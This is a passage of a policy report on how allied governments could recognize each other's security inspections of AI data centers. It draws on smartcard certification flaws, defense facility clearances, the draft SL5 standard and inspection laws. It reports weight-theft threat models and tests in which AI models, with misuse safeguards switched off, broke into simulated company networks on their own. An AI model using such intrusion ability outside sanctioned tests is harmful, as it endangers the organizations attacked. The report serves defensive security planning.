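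Some components are used in many certified products. In *Chain of trust*, the chip with the most dependent certificates had the ROCA flaw, and 77 other products relied on it directly or indirectly. In November 2023, the ten most influential chips in use affected 23% of all smartcards with valid certificates. Chips with higher assurance levels also tended to have more products depending on them. Data centers would have a similar problem, since many of them use the same servers and management software. If inspectors in one country wrongly approved a server model and other countries accepted their finding, the error could spread to sites across the alliance.

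Finding out which products had the flaw was also hard. On June 20, 2017, an affected Austrian company's incident report went to all EU member states. It named two smartcard products and their supplier, but not Infineon. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections.

Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the problem from the two products in the report. They found more than a hundred related certificates, but not the Estonian card's, because that card used a different Infineon chip with the same library. To find it, they had to search for the library itself. Governments that recognize each other's certificates therefore need a record of shared components and a way to warn each other quickly.

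### EUCLEAK

Infineon had another serious flaw in its software for about 14 years before anyone reported it. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, published it in *EUCLEAK* in September 2024. The flaw was in the code for a common type of digital signature. One step of the calculation took slightly more or less time depending on a secret number. An attacker could measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions to work out that number and then the private key.

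Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to their accounts. The attacker needs to get hold of the device, open it and take measurements for a few minutes, with equipment that costs about $11,000. This makes EUCLEAK much less dangerous to most people than ROCA, but resisting physical attacks is one of the main purposes of a security chip. Yubico, the manufacturer, had already replaced Infineon's code in new devices but could not update the old ones.

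According to Roche, about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability testing had missed the flaw. That so many missed it suggests that refusing recognition would not have helped much. Another government that ordered its own evaluation, using the same methods, would probably have missed it too. Recognition may still have contributed, since some of the evaluators may have relied on earlier work on the same code.

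ROCA mainly shows how far an error can spread once certifiers have accepted it. EUCLEAK warns against relying on more inspections of the same kind to catch errors. Allies inspecting data centers would benefit from occasionally letting a team that had not helped write the checklist attack a certified site in any way it chose.

### Whether certified products are more secure

Because two famous flaws do not show whether certification works in general, Janovsky and colleagues used *sec-certs* to compare 5,356 certificates with the main US database of known vulnerabilities. They found matches for 362 certificates, or about 7%. The true number is probably higher, because the database is incomplete and the automated matching was cautious. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The rest were already public, although some products may have included fixes for them.

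The study also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, assurance level had a correlation of −0.02 with the number of vulnerabilities and −0.28 with their average severity. Products with higher levels therefore tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but not noticeably fewer of them.

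This is modest evidence for thorough evaluations. It does not prove that the evaluations prevented severe flaws, since careful developers may be more likely to seek a high level. The analysis also leaves out smartcards, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. Smartcards make up most of the certificates at EAL4 and above, so the study provides little evidence about the products that get the closest scrutiny.

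Defenders of the Common Criteria argue that critics expect too much. Patel points out that a certificate shows only that a laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against a particular list of requirements, not that the product has no flaws. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ROCA alone discredits certification, but it is less convincing as a defense of what buyers get, because companies can write the security target to avoid awkward questions. For example, Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to its local network.

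Certificates can also become outdated quickly. They normally remain on the CCRA's list for five years, but a software company may release a security update within days. Customers then have to choose between the certified version, which has a known flaw, and a safer version that nobody has certified. Certificates can be extended to cover minor updates, but the process can be slow. In one case, a company used it to fix three vulnerabilities three years after certification, though all three were public before the certificate was issued.

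A certificate tied to one exact configuration would suit a data center badly because the equipment changes so often, and it could discourage the operator from installing an urgent fix. A CCRA technical group on evaluating cloud products published a second version of its guidance in March 2025. The factory audits may be a better model, because they examine how a company controls access and handles changes. An inspector could certify that a data center's operator checks security updates and installs them promptly, without certifying every update.

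## Security clearances of defense contractor sites among allies

Allied governments already accept each other's assurances about the security of some sensitive buildings. A British company that makes parts for an American weapon may have to keep American secrets on its premises. Before sending them, American officials ask the British government whether the site has a facility security clearance, and they do not have to inspect it themselves. Facility clearances are designed for cases where national security is at stake, whereas some governments reserve the right to refuse each other's IT security certificates in such cases.

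### An American request about a British factory

A facility security clearance is a government's decision that a company may have access to classified information up to a certain level. The Defense Security Service's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2018) calls it "an administrative determination", made from a national security standpoint. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has since taken over facility clearances in the United States. The British also call a cleared site a List X site.

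If the US Navy wants a firm in Bristol to build radar parts from drawings classified SECRET, the Navy's main contractor needs an export authorization before it can negotiate with the firm. The contractor's security officer then fills in a form with the site's name and address, a security contact, the level of clearance required and the contract that makes it necessary. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the reply has to come through government channels, so the firm cannot vouch for its own clearance.

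The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) describes how British officials respond when the Americans ask about a site. If the site has a clearance, they confirm it. If it doesn't, they can consider starting the clearance process at the foreign authority's request, but they turn down requests from the firm itself. They issue no certificates, so anyone who wants to know whether a site has a clearance must ask. Asking is less convenient than checking a certificate, but a firm could keep a certificate long after its clearance had lapsed.

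The American side has to repeat the check every year. Between checks, the Bristol site remains subject to British rules, and its own security officers must inspect it regularly and audit the foreign secrets it holds.

At least in Britain and the United States, companies cannot get clearances without a specific need for them. An American company needs a sponsor to show that it has a reason to see classified material. DCSA's *The Facility Clearance Process* (2024) reports that the agency receives nearly 2,300 sponsorships a year and rejects half of them. The agency issues about 1,200 clearances a year. It also rejects more than 70% of the document packages that companies submit, though some of those rejections may reflect bad paperwork more than bad security.

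### What the host government examines

Australia's equivalent is the Defence Industry Security Program. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security Principles Framework* (2025) requires a company to have a director or senior executive who can obtain a personal clearance and take responsibility for security. Officials assess the company's cybersecurity, read its security plans and interview its security officers. For some levels of membership, they also accredit the building and the computer network. Members report every year. Officials select some for desk audits based on risk, and also conduct "deep-dive" audits that include inspecting documents.

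They also look for foreign ownership, control or influence. A factory with excellent locks can still leak secrets if a foreign shareholder can appoint its managers. The company must report later changes of ownership too. Governments differ on who counts as foreign. British officials would treat an American owner of the Bristol firm as foreign, while the Navy would treat it as domestic. The United States may soon ask more companies about their ownership. The law firm Skadden (2026) describes a proposed rule under which companies with unclassified American defense contracts above $5 million would have to disclose foreign ownership and might have to reduce the risk from it.

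Governments share the vetting of people in much the same way, and a person's home country usually does it because it has the records. British staff need a Security Check to see a partner's SECRET material and the more demanding Developed Vetting for TOP SECRET. In a diplomatic note published by the UK government, the United States accepts that employees with British clearances may have access to classified American defense articles. People from third countries are harder to accommodate. The Bristol firm would usually need written American approval before putting a Brazilian engineer on the radar job.

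### Treaties, annexes and contracts

Several layers of rules support the answer the Americans get about Bristol. The top layer is a general security agreement, in which two governments promise to protect each other's classified information. Britain and the United States signed theirs on April 14, 1961. An industrial security annex of April 18, 1984, extends it to companies, according to the text of a later treaty published by the UK government.

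National rules put these promises into practice. The main American one is *International security requirements* (32 CFR 117.19), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that governs contractors. It explains that a bilateral agreement requires each government to give the other's secrets "substantially the same degree of protection" as the other does. The agreement also restricts the recipient's use and disclosure of the information, but it does not oblige either government to share anything.

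The arrangement therefore combines equivalence with reliance. The Americans accept that British security rules protect a SECRET drawing about as well as their own would. But they still decide whether to send each drawing, and if they lost confidence in British security, they could send fewer. They would not have to prove a violation or wait out a notice period first, as the aviation regulators might.

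The last layer is the contract with the Bristol firm. It must forbid the firm from showing the drawings to third parties without permission and require it to report any loss to the British authorities. The firm must put similar terms into any subcontract that involves the drawings.

### Making different systems fit

The allies do not all use the same classification levels. Britain has no CONFIDENTIAL level, so it generally handles a partner's CONFIDENTIAL documents as SECRET. It also has no RESTRICTED level, and protects a partner's RESTRICTED documents as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, with additional controls such as approved encryption. In 2002, Australian officials told a parliamentary committee that the United States would treat Australian RESTRICTED information like its own CONFIDENTIAL information. When a level has no exact match, the recipient tends to add protection. One official acknowledged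 that there is "always an element of subjectivity" in deciding how much harm a leak would do.

National rules sometimes conflict. The American contract terms require a foreign recipient to re-mark documents with its own government's equivalent classification, but the British guidance says not to put a British classification on a partner's documents, so the Bristol firm could hardly follow both.

The Multinational Industrial Security Working Group, a forum for allied security authorities, has written standard documents to deal with such problems. Partners in joint projects can use its model security instruction (1989) "to reconcile differences in national policies". Its *Facility Security Clearance Information Sheet* (1991) has one section for the question about a site and another for the reply, so that authorities could settle the matter by fax. Its *Standard International Visit Procedures*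 (2007) set a common process for visits. A British engineer who needs to visit an American plant to discuss the radar applies through the security authorities of both countries and should allow about 20 working days.

None of these forms requires governments to rewrite their laws. A common form for data center inspections would not require this either, but it would help only governments that already trusted each other's inspectors.

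### How the governments check each other

The agreement between the United States and Australia, signed in June 2002, replaced three arrangements that were not legally binding, two of them from 1950, after the United States asked for a treaty. It provides for little checking. Each government must describe its security standards on request and announce changes in its laws that affect the other's secrets. If a government loses any of the other's secrets, it must say so immediately, investigate, and report its findings and its response.

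Representatives of one country can visit sites in the other for official purposes by submitting a request through the embassy. But defense officials told the parliamentary committee that there was no formal monitoring regime. The two security authorities were in regular contact, which might include visits, and each country audited its own companies. The aviation and drug agreements, by contrast, provide for regular checks on the partner's inspectors.

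Perhaps Australia and the United States need less checking because each holds so many of the other's secrets. If Australia were careless with American documents, it could expect to receive fewer of them. The two governments also had half a century of experience with each other before they signed their agreement. A newer partner's promises would be harder to judge without that history.

The EU does more checking at the start. Its security rules provide for assessment visits, in which EU officials check whether an outside country's security regulations and procedures work before the two sides exchange classified information. The EU's agreement with Australia, as published by the Australian Parliament, requires "an equivalent level of protection" and leaves the practical details to separate security arrangements. Assessment visits are a form of peer assessment because they examine a national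 system, and they don't replace the host's inspections of individual sites.

### What auditors found in Australia

Foreign governments have to trust much of an ally's oversight of its contractors without verifying it, and at least once they trusted it too much. Australia's contractor security program is supposed to give confidence to foreign governments as well as the Australian government. In 2021 the Australian National Audit Office found the defense department's administration of the program "partially effective".

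The department had 16,503 active contracts, worth A$202.4 billion, and did not know which of them required the company to belong to the program. It had opened membership to any interested Australian company in April 2019 without preparing for the extra applications, which then took an average of 6.6 months to process. By June 2021 it had admitted 657 companies and had 591 applications waiting. Of the companies in the queue, 237 were already working under a defense contract, and 153 of those had contracts supporting a current military operation.

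The department rarely checked existing members. It had completed four deep-dive audits and begun five more. It knew of nine major security incidents but had not used any of its available penalties, such as those in the contracts, in response. The auditors concluded that the department had bought goods and services from companies that had not met the program's requirements.

Most of these contracts did not necessarily involve American secrets, so the audit does not prove that any leaked. But an American official who asked about an Australian site in 2020 could have been correctly told that it was a member without learning that the department seldom checked members after they joined. A relying state would therefore need to see how the host runs its inspections, as the drug regulators do.

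The Australian Department of Defence accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. It later told parliament that it had improved its data and introduced a new system for managing its dealings with companies. The auditors had also found no set steps for dealing with a company that breaks the rules, and the 2025 rules include these steps, which range from formal advice to expulsion.

Nobody outside government can say how often cleared sites lose an ally's secrets. The agreement between Australia and the United States requires Australia to report a loss to the American government, but not to the public. Even the list of countries that have security agreements with the United States is not public, because some of them asked for confidentiality. Britain's 2020 list of its general security agreements names eight countries but omits the United States, despite the two countries' 1961 agreement.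 The long life of these arrangements suggests that the governments find them useful, but it is weaker evidence that they work, because outsiders see only the failures that someone chooses to disclose.

### The theft of F-35 and P-8 data

In one failure that became public, hackers broke into an aerospace engineering company in Adelaide with about 50 employees in July 2016. They took some 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 fighter, the P-8 surveillance aircraft and other equipment, including material restricted under American arms export rules. *F-35 stealth fighter data stolen in Australia defence hack* (2017) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, learned of the breach only in November.

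The company was four levels down the chain of subcontractors, according to SBS's *Identity unknown for hacker who stole sensitive defence data*. It ran software that nobody had updated for 12 months and a web portal that would have accepted "admin" or "guest" as both username and password, according to the National Law Review.

Officials differed in how seriously they described the breach. Christopher Pyne, the minister for defense industry, said the data was commercial and not classified. *Hackers Stole Restricted F-35 Data From an Australian Contractor* (Morris, 2017) reported that a spokesman for the F-35 program also said the hackers had not obtained classified data. But Mitchell Clarke of the Signals Directorate called the breach "extensive and extreme", according to ARN, and said the stolen data included technical information on smart bombs and several naval vessels. The hackers had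 used a tool popular with Chinese cybercriminals, but Pyne said he did not know who they were and that they might not have worked for a state.

If the data was unclassified, the theft does not count against the facility clearance system, which protects only classified information. British officials, for instance, will not clear a site that handles nothing above RESTRICTED. But that distinction is a legal one, and a foreign air force might still learn a lot from 30 gigabytes of unclassified engineering data. The case also shows that sensitive information can end up far from the large contractor that governments know best.

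The United States has been less willing to rely on its allies' checks for unclassified data than for classified data. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program requires defense suppliers to show that they protect sensitive government information. The Australian Department of Defence warns in its *Industry Engagement Update* (2026) that these requirements can apply to a company through its contracts even if it does all the work in Australia. A company whose Australian clearance is enough for classified material may therefore still have to meet an American standard for unclassified material.

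The second phase of the American program was due to start on November 10, 2026, but the US Department of War's *About CMMC* announced on July 13 that the department was suspending it for a comprehensive review. The first phase, in which companies assess themselves, stayed in place. Self-assessment would have relied on the Adelaide company to notice and report that its password was "admin".

### Cleared factories and AI data centers

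Facility clearances deal with foreign intelligence services and disloyal employees, the most serious threats to model weights, yet governments still let the host country do the inspecting. In that respect, the clearances are encouraging for AI data centers, which could use many of the same precautions. Vetting staff, escorting visitors and naming an executive responsible for security would all help with the short-term contractors who worry Shah and Feldman.

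The main difference is who owns the secret. The US government owns its classified drawings, so it can label them, decide who sees them and require that any loss be reported. In the hypothetical Alberta data center, the weights belong to a British company. Unless Britain classified the weights, a security agreement would not require Canada to give them special protection, much as with the unclassified data in Adelaide. If Britain did classify them, everyone with access would need a clearance, and the developer's foreign engineers might need approval from one or both governments.

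Ownership also affects the fear of spying by the host government. When the Americans send drawings to Bristol, the drawings normally go through a representative of the British government. The Americans have already decided that Britain may have the information, so a British inspector who sees it on the factory floor learns nothing forbidden. But the British developer in Alberta may not want the Canadian government to have its model weights at all, and a Canadian clearance would not protect the weights from that government.

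Defense contractors and data center operators are both usually private companies, but a contractor that loses its clearance loses its classified work. An operator with mostly commercial customers has a weaker reason to cooperate.

Colocation centers pose another difficulty because other customers rent racks near the developer's, whereas a defense contractor can keep outsiders out of the room where it stores its drawings. The operator could put the developer's servers in a separate hall with its own vetted staff, and the host could clear only that hall. The hall would still share power, cooling and perhaps the network with the rest of the building, so inspectors would have to examine those too.

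Even with a clearance for the hall, American officials would still need end-use checks on the chips.

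## Security standards, inspection powers and auditors for AI data centers

Governments have adopted requirements for aircraft repair stations, drug factories and defense contractors, and inspectors check for compliance with them. Allied governments have no known common requirements for frontier AI data centers. The most detailed candidate is a draft from a nonprofit group, and the US government is working on another. Allies also give their officials quite different powers to enter a data center, and the latest American commitments depend on auditors that AI companies will hire themselves.

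### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND's Security Levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how someone might steal a model's weights. They identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

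Each level is designed for a stronger attacker than the last. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and Level 3 crime syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of leading intelligence services, and Level 5 should withstand their highest-priority operations. A Level 5 attack is comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

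These definitions help a government decide how much protection a model needs, but an inspector cannot test a data center by hiring 1,000 experts to try to break in. Somebody first has to translate each level into specific requirements for walls, locks and network rules.

Current best practice does not reach Level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier AI companies at roughly Level 3. That estimate may be too high, because Level 3 is supposed to protect against insiders. The same article describes a reported breach in April 2026, when a contractor's access let unauthorized people use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release, though they did not necessarily get the weights.

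### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out specific requirements for Level 5. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that consults AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, so version 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chip designs.

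The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls have blanks for each organization to fill in. One, for example, requires access control vestibules at locations the organization chooses, and the overlay specifies every entrance to and exit from the most sensitive areas. The overlay adapts 43 controls in 10 families, such as personnel security and supply chain risk, although 10 of the 43 mostly refer the reader to another NIST publication. Inspectors who already know the catalog could learn the overlay quickly, which favors Americans, since allied inspectors may have trained on something else.

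The draft divides a site into zones. All equipment that can access the protected models stays in "Red Zones", hardened rooms without outside network connections. Inside them, "Weight Enclaves" contain the machines that work directly with the model weights.

Several of the requirements would be easy to verify:

- **Vestibules.** Every Red Zone entrance needs a small room with two interlocking doors, so that a stranger cannot follow an employee inside. An inspector could compare the doors with the building plan, then try to get two people through on one badge.
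- **Encryption between sites.** Each link between facilities must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Both need validation under a US cryptography standard, FIPS 140-3, at its Level 3 or higher. An inspector could trace the cable, read the model numbers and look them up in NIST's public list.
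- **Shielded racks.** Computers give off electromagnetic signals that can reveal what they are processing. Racks in a Weight Enclave must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, across a wide range of frequencies. An inspector could put a transmitter in a closed rack and measure what gets out. The Task Force is still considering whether a weaker requirement would be enough.
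- **Two-person rule.** Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. An inspector could pick a few nights at random and compare the entry logs with the vetting records and with footage from cameras outside the doors.

### Where inspectors would agree and disagree

If a Canadian and a British inspector looked at the same link between two facilities, they would almost certainly agree on whether it had two encryption devices from different companies. Governments could recognize each other's findings of this kind without much risk.

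They could easily disagree about the limit on how fast data may leave a Weight Enclave. The limit relies on the size of model weights, which IAPS describes as terabyte-scale. If the hardware slows the outgoing data enough, a thief who has defeated every other defense still needs a long time to copy the model. But the draft does not set a number, so operators have to choose a limit that makes theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales".

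Suppose the British developer in Alberta has weights that take up 2 terabytes. Copying them would take 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, or 231 days at 100 kilobytes per second. Both inspectors can measure the speed, but one might think 23 days is plenty of time to notice a theft. The other might point out that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have stayed undetected in important American networks for months or even years, as IAPS notes.

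Allies could settle this by agreeing beforehand on the minimum time that copying the weights must take. If they chose one year, the limit for this model would be about 63 kilobytes per second, and the inspector would only have to measure the transfer rate. Governments would still have to make a judgment, but they would make it once, in a negotiation, instead of leaving it to each inspector.

Some requirements are harder to fix this way. For example, operators must screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate AI models, but set their own thresholds for what counts as suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that existing screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Two governments could agree on a threshold but would still have little reason to think a site that met it was safe.

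### Obstacles to using the draft abroad

The draft bases its building rules on ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive for rooms that hold highly classified information, but it lets the site's own security chief approve the rooms and does not provide for an outside inspector. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government approval. A state relying on the certificate would have good reason to doubt it, because the person who signs it works for the company that needs it. The original American rules include a standard for agencies to use each other's approved rooms, but those agencies can rely on a government accreditation.

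Vetting is also a problem outside the United States. The draft's disclosure form follows the one the US government uses for security clearances, but companies may use only sources lawfully available to them. The Task Force has not yet worked out equivalent screening for foreign citizens and international offices. Many of the technicians at the Alberta site would be Canadian, and Canada could vet them itself, much as governments already vet defense contractors' staff for each other. The Task Force suspects that companies may need government help with vetting in any case.

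The ban on outside connections is also unsuitable for much of the industry. A data center that sells computing power over the internet could keep a closed section for its most valuable models, but the customer-facing part could not meet the draft's requirements. Operators also cannot yet buy chips with all the necessary protections, and designing these into chips takes years. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, the protection of data in memory depends partly on the server's main processor, whereas the draft requires the AI chip to control it.

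### NIST's draft, the CAISI framework and RAND's SL3 standard

The US government's own work is at an earlier stage. NIST published the initial public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) on July 27. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for threats that this guidance does not cover.

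The draft of SP 800-239 covers only the computing environment, meaning how people access, manage, compute with and store data for AI work. A separate effort will cover the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff. An inspector who followed SP 800-239 alone could therefore approve a data center without checking its physical security.

It is also an analysis with basic recommendations, and it will need further work to become a set of requirements. Guo and Tomlinson accepted comments until September 25, 2026, and there was no known final version by early December. Companies do not have to follow it, but Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that earlier NIST publications ended up in government contracts. SP 800-53 is one of them. If this document were also written into contracts, an allied company that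 wanted American government work might have to meet the requirements wherever its data center was.

Two other efforts were on the agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July. Bennett Tomlinson, who co-wrote the NIST draft, spoke about an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works on AI. Guo and Tomlinson say a security framework for the entire data center is still being developed, so the CAISI framework will probably cover the walls, staff and supply chain eventually. Jair Aguirre of RAND presented an SL3 standard. Neither document is known to be available as an adopted standard that allied inspectors could use.

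The SL3 standard may be more useful to allies than SL5, at least at first, because more sites could meet it. IAPS also recommends developing a standard in phases, starting with current best practices. Governments could then require it when they buy computing power or approve chip exports. The Common Criteria countries likewise found it easiest to recognize each other's more basic evaluations. But a Level 3 certificate would not reassure the British government about the Alberta site if its main worry was a foreign intelligence service.

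### Existing standards

Allies could instead start with ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security that data centers already use. A company identifies its risks, chooses controls to address them, and has an outside certifier check that its system works. National accreditation bodies assess the certifiers and have arrangements for accepting each other's accreditations. These arrangements already provide much of what international recognition requires.

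However, the standard lets a company choose many of its controls based on its own view of the risks, so two certified data centers can protect their model weights in quite different ways. A foreign government can learn from the certificate that the company manages security systematically, but not whether it could keep out a particular attacker.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examined ISO/IEC 27001, SP 800-53 and several other widely used standards. Its main finding was that, although many of their requirements remain useful, the standards were not designed for AI training. For example, ordinary data centers inspect traffic as it enters and leaves, but in a training cluster huge amounts of data move between the chips inside, where there may be no practical place to inspect it.

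Existing standards also have inadequate rules for protecting checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training so they can resume after a failure. Checkpoints are convenient to steal because they contain the model. The standards' coverage is also too thin for the small controllers that administrators use to manage servers remotely. An attacker who takes over these controllers may be able to spread from one server to the whole cluster.

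FAI recommends adding an overlay to a proven catalog, as the SL5 Task Force is doing. FAI's analysis covers only single-owner, single-tenant data centers used for training. Colocation would add further problems.

The UK's Cyber Assessment Framework relies even more on judgment than ISO/IEC 27001. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote it mainly for operators of essential services. It describes outcomes, such as controlling who can access important systems, rather than prescribing equipment, and provides indicators to help assessors decide whether an organization has achieved those outcomes. The framework can adapt to unusual facilities. At the NIST workshop, Tom Green of the University of Bristol described adopting it for an AI supercomputer. But two assessors can reasonably disagree about whether the same access controls are adequate, so another government would need to see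 their reasoning as well as the result.

A joint standard could combine the two approaches. Inspectors could check fixed requirements, such as the paired encryption devices, and write a fuller report where they had to use judgment. The relying state could accept the results of the fixed checks outright and treat the report as evidence.

### Who may enter and inspect

A security standard is of little use if operators can refuse inspections. Singapore's law gives its regulator a role in data center resilience, and the six jurisdictions below have taken different approaches. Laws in this area are changing quickly. The British and Canadian entries include government bills as introduced in 2025, which may differ from the final versions.

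| Jurisdiction | Main powers | Main limit for AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 let regulators enter the premises of regulated companies or appoint someone else to inspect. A 2025 bill extends the rules to data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. | The new duties need further regulations before they take full effect. |
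| European Union | The NIS2 Directive tells member states to give their authorities powers of on-site inspection, random checks and security audits over large data center providers. | A company's in-house data center does not count as a data center service. |
| Japan | The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets ministries screen important equipment and inspect designated infrastructure companies. | The original list of sectors did not include data centers as a separate category. |
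| South Korea | Disaster rules cover large data centers. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets officials enter AI companies' premises to investigate certain suspected violations. | Neither law focuses on theft of model weights. |
| Canada | Bill C-8, introduced in 2025, lets regulators enter and examine critical computer systems in sectors such as banking, energy and telecommunications. | The bill does not list data centers as a separate sector. |
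| Australia | The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 lets officials demand information and enter premises with consent or a warrant. | It covers data centers mainly when they serve governments or other critical infrastructure. |

Most of these laws, like Singapore's, exist to keep services running and protect them from cyberattacks, so an official who used them to count chips for the United States or investigate a training run might exceed their purpose. Unless the hypothetical Alberta site fell under one of the listed sectors, a Canadian inspectorate would probably need new legislation or the operator's consent to inspect it. The government could obtain that consent by making inspections a condition of a subsidy or contract.

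None of these laws gives foreign inspectors a general right of entry, but two allow some flexibility. The British regulations let a regulator appoint another person to inspect on its behalf, and that person might be a trusted foreign expert. The EU directive goes further by letting one member state's authority ask another's to carry out an inspection. A data center provider generally answers to the member state where it has its main EU establishment, even if the building is in another. If an Irish company runs a data center in Finland, the Irish authority can ask its Finnish counterpart to inspect the site. Both authorities work under the same directive, an advantage that Canada and Britain lack.

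### Auditors hired by AI companies

A RAND report on strengthening the AI industry's security practices considers several ways the United States could enforce security: a government regime, federal authorization, industry certification and self-regulation. For now, the US government mostly relies on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

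In December the White House announced that six companies would hire outside auditors by December 31 to "monitor model safety". *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also reported January dates for board reviews and for minimum standards for internal controls. The standards are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may not yet know what the standards are when they are hired.

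A foreign government might find such audits useful as evidence, but they could not replace an inspection of a data center. An auditor who monitors model safety may examine how a company tests its models without ever visiting the data centers where they run. The company is also the auditor's client. Companies choose and pay the laboratories in Common Criteria evaluations too, but a national certification body reviews the laboratories' work. The White House commitments, as announced, do not establish a comparable reviewer that an ally could assess.

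Coverage is another difficulty, because Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest data center operators, are not among the six signatories. If the American operator in Alberta is not a signatory either, its site and the British developer could both fall entirely outside the scheme.

If a signatory ran the Alberta site, Britain could still ask for more than the auditor's conclusion, including what the auditor examined, which sites the auditor visited, and what the company fixed afterward. The company would have to consent, because the accord is not known to give foreign governments a right to the reports. Allies could make their requests before the standards are final in January, because adding data center security and a common report format then would be much easier than persuading six companies to change their auditors' contracts later.

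### How long a certificate can stay valid

Security certificates often last for years. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate normally runs for three years, with shorter audits in between, and Common Criteria certificates normally stay on the official list for five. AI is making some kinds of security evidence go out of date much faster.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

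On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

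The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Also, Zero Energy simulated a company network rather than a Weight Enclave without outside connections. The result therefore does not show that an AI model could steal weights from a well-protected data center.

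The result does show how quickly a successful security test can lose its value. Suppose an inspector had certified a network like Zero Energy in April because the best available model could not break in. Eight months later, a newer model could have broken in every time, but a three-year certificate would still have had 28 months to run. Constantin reported that the NCSC responded to the result by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

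Other findings should stay valid longer. If the hardware at the Alberta site really limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, even an attacker with a better hacking model would need 231 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights, unless they found another route or a way to compress them. A certificate could therefore have different expiry dates for different findings, with several years for the building and perhaps a few months for an attack test.

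The SL5 draft already sets some intervals of this kind, such as new screening every 13 months for staff in the highest vetting tier. It also requires operators to test whether someone could smuggle data out, but lets them decide how often. Allies would want to agree on that interval, because an operator could otherwise test once and rely on the result for years.

Instead of setting a fixed expiry date, governments could agree that the attack test expires whenever a new model breaks into a reference network with similar defenses. They could also repeat the test often, since the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts was $168. A weekly attempt would cost under $9,000 a year in model use, although building a realistic copy of the site's network and reviewing the results would cost much more. Inspectors would also need access to the strongest models with their safeguards off, which developers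 have good reasons to limit.

NIST's work supports more continuous checking. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots", while AI data centers change so often that they need automated, real-time records. In a separate announcement in June, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI. It concerns the security of AI systems, not buildings, but the two overlap when an AI system helps run or defend a data center.

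The SL5 draft calls for chips to be checked continuously through attestation. Each chip would produce a signed record of its identity and the firmware it booted with, and a government could verify the signature remotely without trusting the server that houses the chip. This could keep a certificate current between visits. But the records would reveal more about the site than a certificate does, and someone would still have to make sure that they covered every chip.

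More frequent testing would make recognition more attractive because it would save more duplicate visits, but relying states would also depend more on the host's testers keeping up with new attack methods. If those testers underwent peer assessment only about every five years, like Common Criteria certification bodies, a team that passed in 2026 could still be using the same methods in 2031.

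## Joint model testing by government AI institutes

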